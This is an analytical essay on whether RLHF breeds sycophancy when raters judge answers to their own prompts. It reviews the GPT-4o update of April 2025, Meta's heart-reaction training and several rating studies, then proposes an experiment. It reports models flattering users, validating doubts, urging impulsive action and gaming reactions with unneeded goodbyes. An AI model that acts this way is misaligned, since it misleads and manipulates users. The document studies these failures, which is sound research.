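The effect was modest, and part of it came from the suppressing rubrics. With a neutral rubric, inappropriate agreement occurred in 37.89 percent of cases, so emphasizing one of these values added about 2 points and suppressing it removed about 1. But the difference between the paired rubrics was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it further. It had been 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500.

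The result is limited as evidence about ordinary practice because Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately looked for values that would encourage agreement. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasizing a value raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. They also used only one small model and one training method, and they caution against treating 2.95 points as an estimate of how much sycophancy AI judges cause in real products.

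Human raters also work from instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, which may have had a similar effect. People may follow such guidance less consistently than an AI judge does, and they may resist it when they know the user is wrong. But if an instruction leads them to favor the author's view, giving the same instruction to different people won't remove the effect.

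## What happens when the ratings come from a product's own users?

People who click the thumbs-up under a ChatGPT reply get no instructions on how to rate it. They write the prompts, rate the replies and use the product themselves, so no other source of ratings links raters to users more closely.

Someone who tells a chat app that her sister has no right to be angry with her is probably in a real quarrel and may act on the advice, whereas a crowdworker might invent the quarrel just to have something to type. In the earlier model, m (the chance that the rater shares the stated view) should therefore be close to 1 for the app user.

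In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta regard the closeness between raters and users as an advantage. They argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want.

Product users aren't always sincere, though. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions about ChatGPT, describes people who tested it on purpose. One gave it weak business ideas to see whether it would object. Some visitors to Chatbot Arena test models in a similar way.

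A thumbs-up also contains less information than a comparison. The user sees one answer and marks it or ignores it, so there is no pair in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. To find out whether users favor agreement, a developer has to compare clicks across conversations that differ in user, topic and much else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

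OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

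OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Users' approval also influenced the outcome after training. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to launch the model based on the users' response. So even if the thumbs reward had had no effect during training, the approval of people rating their own conversations would still have helped this version replace the old one.

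The episode is weak evidence about how training on the clicks changed the model. OpenAI shipped several changes together and didn't report how a version without the new reward behaved. It called its explanation an early assessment.

Its explanation also includes two mechanisms, only one of which requires users to favor agreement. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a frank one on the primary signal, while both score equally on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal receives 30 percent of the total weight, the flattering answer's disadvantage shrinks from 1 point to 0.7. Training will then produce more flattery, even though users didn't favor it. If the flattering answer instead scores 1 point higher on the thumbs signal, the disadvantage shrinks to 0.4. Both mechanisms may have contributed, and the published accounts don't show how much each did.

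### Changing only the weight on users' reactions

Han and colleagues ran a controlled test, which the GPT-4o episode lacked. People using Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart, treating replies without one as negative examples.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments, and differed only in the weight on the predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They randomly assigned real users to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

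The version with the moderate weight received 9.7 percent more hearts than the one with none, and the version with the highest weight received 28 percent more. Hearts are rare, so the larger increase was only from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand replies. The smaller increase is barely distinguishable from chance, with a margin of error running from less than 1 percent to about 19 percent. The average helpfulness score fell by 4 percent at the moderate weight and 16 percent at the highest.

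The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. They learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent at the highest weight. People often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data replies with "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one.

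The test shows that users' reactions can change a model's behavior when everything else in the training stays the same. But Han and colleagues measured tone, such as cheerful goodbyes, and didn't report whether the models agreed more often with views that users stated.

### Who chooses to click

Users give a heart to about one in a thousand replies from Meta's chatbot, so the people who click could differ a great deal from the people who don't. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations with the chatbot. When they trained a model to get more hearts, the largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

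This kind of selection can make a minority's preference look like the majority's. Suppose 80 percent of users with a mistaken view would rather be corrected, but click on only one correction in a thousand. The other 20 percent want agreement and click on one agreeing reply in a hundred. If the assistant agrees half the time, agreeing replies will get two and a half times as many clicks as corrections, even though a poll of the same users would favor corrections by four to one.

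Users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, have the same weakness as evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgment or take over a personal decision. In feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. When the risk was a distorted picture of reality, the most common cause was sycophantic validation.

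People who have such conversations may simply like Claude more or be readier to give ratings. They also never saw a more challenging reply to the same message, so nobody knows how they would have rated one. The share of risky conversations in the feedback rose over the year, and the researchers say one possible reason is a change in who gives feedback.

### People discussing their own conflicts

Only some users choose to rate a product's answers, but an experiment can avoid this problem by asking every participant for a rating. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments of this kind, with 2,405 participants in the United States. The previous section covered the effects on people's willingness to make peace, and this one focuses on the ratings.

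In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers recruited 1,713 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and turned away about half because they couldn't recall a conflict close enough to one of four examples. The rest talked to a version of GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned whether its instructions were to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

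In the other two experiments, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post. Other Reddit users had judged the post's writer to be in the wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Participants then read one reply that either took the writer's side or didn't. One experiment also varied how friendly the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

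The table shows how much higher participants rated the sycophantic replies, in points on scales of about seven points.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, friendliness varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
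| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People discussing their own conflicts rated the quality of the model that took their side about 9 percent higher, and their intention to use it again 13 percent higher. They were paid to take part, but the conflicts were real, so their ratings are closer to product feedback than most crowdworkers' ratings are.

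The preference was smallest in the live chat on all four measures, the reverse of what one would expect if people rewarded agreement because the conflict was their own. This does not count heavily against the author-coupling conjecture, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The live chat ran for eight rounds and dealt with real conflicts that were deliberately ambiguous and low in stakes. The imagined cases used a single message and came from posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed, and participants had been asked to take the writer's part. Still, the results suggest that a person who only imagines being the author can favor agreement at least as strongly as a real author.

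The comparison also exaggerates the contrast that users normally face, because the alternative to the sycophantic model condemned the participant's conduct. The researchers did not include a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being blamed.

### Accuracy and approval in everyday tasks

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, set up four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" version was told to agree where it could and criticize gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version was told to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no special instructions.

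They first tested the four versions without human participants. On one set of questions, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 55 percent of the time, the baseline 72 percent and the hard-sycophantic version 90 percent. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82 percent of the time, the baseline 60 percent and the hard-sycophantic version 9 percent. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions that didn't include a user's opinion.

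Two groups of paid participants then used the assistants, with each person randomly assigned one version. In the first group, 200 people discussed stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback.

In the discussions, participants rated the objective assistant lowest. After statistical adjustment, it scored 0.78 points below the baseline for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. People's confidence in their opinions also fell in 14 percent of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 4 percent of those with the baseline.

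People who worked with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for the baseline, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

Naveed and Fain call the pattern an accuracy-approval gap. The accuracy figures come from factual tests, while the ratings come from policy discussions, which had no correct answer, so the gap doesn't show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one.

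The two sycophantic versions agreed with users more than the baseline did in most of the tests, but participants didn't rate them significantly higher. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. But if more agreement always led to more approval, participants should have rated the hard-sycophantic assistant clearly higher. People may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra agreement, and an ordinary assistant already rarely contradicts them.

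### What are these users rewarding?

Users may approve of an agreeable reply because it matches their beliefs, or because it praises or comforts them. Only the first reason would mean they are favoring their own views, and the evidence from product users fits the second at least as well.

Friendliness alone doesn't seem to explain the ratings in the *Science* experiments. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the replies in the warm style of a close friend, quality ratings didn't change significantly, so participants were responding to the verdict itself. But a verdict of "you did nothing wrong" can either confirm what someone believes or relieve her of guilt. The researchers mention a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model tells her she did what was right for her, which contradicts her stated belief but may still please her. The researchers asked participants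 how right they thought they had been only after the chat, when the model had already influenced their answers, so the ratings can't be sorted by what people believed at the start.

Naveed and Fain recorded participants' opinions beforehand, so they could have compared replies that matched each participant's opinion with replies that didn't. Instead, they compared the four versions of the assistant. They also acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have objected to how the objective assistant disagreed.

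Users give good ratings for different reasons. Meta's users gave hearts mainly to encouraging messages and friendly farewells, but also to factual answers that seemed correct to them. Those answers could have been rewarded for agreeing with the user, since an answer seems correct to a user when it fits what she already believes. Claude's users gave above-average approval to conversations in which Claude risked taking over their decisions, for example by writing their messages to a partner. Those users were rewarding a service, and they may have had no belief for the reply to match.

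Noshin and colleagues found many people on Reddit who were irritated by replies that open with praise, and others who worried about an assistant that never objected to a bad plan. People dealing with trauma or loneliness often sought affirmation. These opinions come from people who chose to post about the subject, but they show that affirmation can comfort some users and annoy others, and that either reaction can be separate from wanting one's beliefs confirmed.

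The appeal of praise and comfort probably also depends on the rater being the user, because people get little pleasure from a compliment meant for someone else. Product feedback could therefore produce more sycophancy than independent ratings do, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, even if raters did not favor answers that match their own views. A model that has learned to match beliefs needs a stated view to agree with, but one that has learned to please people with praise will praise a user who has stated no opinion.

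## What comparison would isolate the effect of rating answers to one's own prompt?

The comparison has to keep the prompt, the two answers and the rater's opinion the same, and change only whether the rater wrote the prompt. Comparing finished assistants can't isolate this effect, because they differ in too many other ways.

### Why finished assistants can't settle it

Comparing assistants by how their developers collected ratings gives only suggestive evidence for the author-coupling conjecture. Anthropic and Meta had people rate answers to their own prompts, while OpenAI's contractors mostly rated answers to customers' prompts. In the 2023 tests by Sharma and colleagues, a user's wrong suggestion misled Meta's LLaMA 2 most and OpenAI's GPT-4 least, roughly as one would expect if the conjecture were true.

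Later models don't fit the pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 assistants from five developers 3,298 messages designed to get them to endorse a doubtful claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed inappropriately with about 28 percent of the messages, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet with about 3 percent. An Anthropic model wrote the messages, which may have made them easier for Anthropic's assistants to see through. But models from the same company also varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini agreed inappropriately with about 41 percent, and its GPT-5.2 with about 5 percent. Those two models also differ in size and age, and outsiders don't know whether different kinds of raters shaped them.

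What a product tells the model about its users can also affect how often it agrees inappropriately. When the researchers put a one-paragraph description of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An assistant that remembers its users could therefore seem more sycophantic than one that doesn't, even if the same people had rated the training data for both.

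Sharma and colleagues also followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed. It then became more sycophantic in two ways, giving kinder feedback on texts that the user liked and going along with users who named the wrong author of a poem. But when the researchers used the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistake about the poet less often. The preference model's effect on this behavior therefore depended on the starting model and how the researchers used the scores.

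Reward models reflect the ratings more directly than finished assistants do. Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they compared the average score of 64 agreeing answers with that of 64 corrections. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the share was similar for all three models.

These scores also predicted how sycophancy changed when the top-scoring answer was picked from a larger batch. It became more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others.

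This still doesn't show whether it matters who the raters were. Shapira and colleagues chose reward models that varied in size and design, and didn't sort them by whether people had rated answers to their own prompts. They also caution that the agreeing answers, which were generated with an instruction to support the user, may have scored well partly because of their encouraging style. Someone could repeat the test on reward models grouped by type of rater, but the groups would probably also differ in their prompts, instructions and starting models.

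### Three groups of raters

A limited search in October 2026 found no published test of the conjecture, though one may exist. The experiment proposed here would compare a prompt's authors with two groups who didn't write it: like-minded outsiders, who share its view, and opposed outsiders, who reject its view.

1. Survey a large group of people on questions that have two opposing answers, such as whether people use only ten percent of their brains. Record which side each person takes and how sure they are. Do this some days before the rating task and include unrelated questions, so that people feel less need to defend what they said.
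2. On each side of each question, randomly choose some people to write a message to an AI assistant that states their view in their own words. The rest become outsiders.
3. Have a model write two answers to each message, one agreeing and one opposing, with similar length, tone and detail.
4. Ask the author, a like-minded outsider and an opposed outsider to choose the better answer. Give all three the same instructions, and don't ask the outsiders to imagine being the author.
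5. Ask everyone for their opinion again, to find out whether the answers changed it.

The researchers should deliberately create answers that disagree, because ordinary sampling produces too little disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that 60 to 80 percent of sets of four answers sampled from a model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader likewise rated 40 to 70 percent of the comparisons in existing datasets as ties.

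Choosing the authors at random makes the comparison between authors and like-minded outsiders a proper experiment. If people chose whether to write, the authors would probably care more about the subject than the outsiders. But nobody can randomly assign beliefs, so like-minded and opposed outsiders may differ in other ways, such as education.

For this reason, half the messages on each question should state one view and half the other. A preference for true answers then cancels out, as it does with the opposite prompts discussed earlier.

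The balance also keeps the two groups of outsiders comparable. If every message stated the myth, all the like-minded outsiders would believe it and all the opposed outsiders would know it was false. With both kinds of message, each group has equal numbers of believers and skeptics.

The questions should be about public facts or policies, because people know more about their own lives than any outsider does. But this restriction excludes questions about people's own quarrels, where they may want support most.

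### What the results would mean

As an invented example, suppose prompt authors choose the agreeing answer 72 percent of the time, like-minded outsiders 66 percent and opposed outsiders 54 percent. The last column of the table shows how many independent ratings each group would need.

| Comparison | What it measures | Result | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded outsiders minus opposed outsiders | Self-agreement | 66 − 54 = 12 points | About 260 |
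| Authors minus like-minded outsiders | Authorship beyond shared belief | 72 − 66 = 6 points | About 930 |
| Average of the two outsider groups, minus 50 percent | Siding with the author | 60 − 50 = 10 points | About 93 |

The 10-point rise in the win rate in the last row means that outsiders sided with the author in about 20 percent of their choices, since half of those choices would have gone to the agreeing answer anyway.

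The 6-point effect of authorship could have several causes. Authors may enjoy seeing their message supported, or writing it may have made them surer of their view. To help distinguish these, researchers could ask another group to write a message stating a view they reject, then rate the answers. If this group favored agreement with the message more than non-authors who also reject the view did, their beliefs couldn't explain the difference, although some might treat the task as a debating exercise.

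The conjecture itself compares authors with an ordinary pool of outsiders, some of whom share the stated view. If m is the share who do, then replacing authors with outsiders lowers the agreeing answer's win rate by

6 + 12 × (1 − m) percentage points.

The reduction is 16.8 points for a view that 10 percent of outsiders hold and 7.2 points for one that 90 percent hold. If outsiders were evenly divided, the agreeing answer would still win 60 percent of the time, so hiring them would remove 12 of the authors' 22 points above 50 percent.

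The conjecture could be true even if writing the prompt made no difference in itself. Suppose authors favored agreement 3 points less than like-minded outsiders, perhaps because they had more reason to want the truth. Self-rating would still produce more agreement if fewer than 75 percent of the outsiders shared the author's view. Developers who knew this would have less reason to worry about who wrote the prompts and more reason to recruit raters with varied opinions.

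### How many ratings the experiment needs

The figures in the table give an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, if the effect is as large as in the example. For a difference between two groups that choose the agreeing answer with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of ratings per group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

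Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The experiment therefore has to be large enough to detect the authorship effect, the smallest in the example. A study with 260 ratings per group would probably detect self-agreement but could easily miss the authorship effect and lead researchers to conclude wrongly that it doesn't exist.

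The formula assumes that ratings are independent, as if each person rated only one pair. Having each person rate several pairs would be cheaper, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If each person rates 20 pairs and the correlation between any two of their ratings is 0.05, the required number of ratings is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group would then need about 1,810 ratings, from about 91 people.

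Questions that divide people evenly are the most practical for this stage. If only 10 percent of people hold a view, researchers have to survey about ten people for every author or like-minded outsider they need on that side.

### From ratings to trained models

The second stage would test whether the differences between raters carry over to models. Researchers would train one reward model on the prompt writers' choices, one on those of like-minded outsiders, and one on those of outsiders selected regardless of their opinions. All three would start from the same model and learn from the same prompts and answers, with one rating per pair of answers.

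This stage needs questions on which opinion is lopsided, because the labels should differ most on prompts that state a minority view. With the invented rates, a reward model trained on authors' choices would score the agreeing answer about 0.94 points higher on a prompt stating a view that 10 percent of people hold. One trained on the choices of a mixed pool of outsiders would score it about 0.21 points higher. If the starting assistant agreed half the time, idealized training with β = 3 would produce agreement rates of about 94 and 65 percent, respectively.

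The test prompts should include new messages on the training questions and messages on questions absent from the training data. A reward model can score well on the training questions by learning which opinion is popular. If it gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user on a new question, whichever side the user takes, that is better evidence that it rewards agreement in general.

The researchers would then train an assistant with each reward model and ask both assistants the same questions from both sides. They could also measure the framing gap used in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026). A model rates the same text on a five-point scale, once after a user says they like it and once after a user says they dislike it. The framing gap is the average difference between the two ratings, so zero means the user's opinion had no effect on average. Because the text doesn't change,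 its quality can't explain a gap.

*From Constitutions to Control* also offers a way to inspect the reward model. If the model's scoring rubric explicitly includes sycophancy, researchers can see how much that item contributes to the reward. They could fit such a model to each group's choices and compare the weights.

Training a reward model would need far more labels than the few thousand the first stage might produce. According to Zhang and colleagues, PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons and HH-RLHF about 169,000. Researchers could save money by simulating each group's choices on a large set of mixed pairs, using the rates they had measured. This would show what a reward model learns from such rates, but it would leave out anything in people's actual choices that the rates don't capture.

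Each training run should also be long enough for any difference between groups of raters to show. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, the effect of the judge's instructions was tiny at first and still growing when training stopped. Each run should be repeated several times so that random variation isn't mistaken for a real difference.

### What existing data could show now

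The easiest partial test would use Community Alignment, whose annotators rated answers both to assigned opening messages and to ones they wrote themselves. Researchers could compare each person's choices in the two situations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues broke their results down by language and country but not by who wrote the prompt.

Separating the two kinds of prompt is feasible. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset of people's values, did so to use only the prompts annotators wrote. This left 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil.

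However, the test might require grading more of Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded only about 9,900 pairs that weren't ties. Distinguishing a 55 percent preference for agreement from a 52 percent one takes about 4,300 independent pairs in each group, and the graded pairs aren't independent, because each choice among four answers produced three of them.

A larger difficulty is that the assigned openings and the annotators' own cover different subjects. Researchers could compare only openings that make similar kinds of claims on similar topics, but too few of the assigned openings might state a view at all. If annotators favored agreement more on their own openings, that would support the conjecture without showing whether shared belief or authorship caused the difference.

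The prompts that many annotators rated could help show how people rate answers to prompts they didn't write. They can't show how people rate answers to their own prompts if a language model wrote these prompts, as it did the assigned openings. Annotators also explained their choice in 44 percent of the dataset's comparisons. An annotator's comment that an answer fits her faith is a direct sign that she chose it because it agrees with her views, although people don't always know or report why they chose something.

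PRISM has the opposite gap, because only the person who wrote each prompt rated the answers. But it would be a good starting point for a smaller version of the experiment. Researchers could find prompts that state a view, pick out pairs where one answer agrees with it and the other doesn't, and recruit outsiders on both sides of the issue to rate them. They would need to pay only for the outsiders' ratings, because PRISM already has ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

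The result would be weaker than the full experiment's. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so they may have cared more about them than the outsiders would. The participants' survey answers describe general values and may not confirm that someone believed a particular claim. Researchers would also have to show the outsiders the same rating scale and earlier messages that the participants saw.

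Even without new raters, PRISM's surveys could help to separate the effect of holding a view from the effect of having written it in the prompt. Some participants probably stated views in the controversy conversations that contradict the values they described in the survey. If they favored answers that agreed with their messages as much as sincere participants did, agreement with their own beliefs would be a poor explanation for the preference. There may be few such cases, and researchers would have to judge from a short profile whether someone was pretending.

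Anthropic may hold more direct evidence. While building HH-RLHF, it had some workers review each other's conversations, including the choices between answers, so two people judged the same pairs but only one had written the prompts. If Anthropic kept those records, it could test the conjecture, at least for crowdworkers, by comparing how often prompt writers and reviewers preferred the more agreeable answer. The comparison couldn't separate self-agreement from the other effects of authorship, because nobody appears to have recorded what the reviewers believed.
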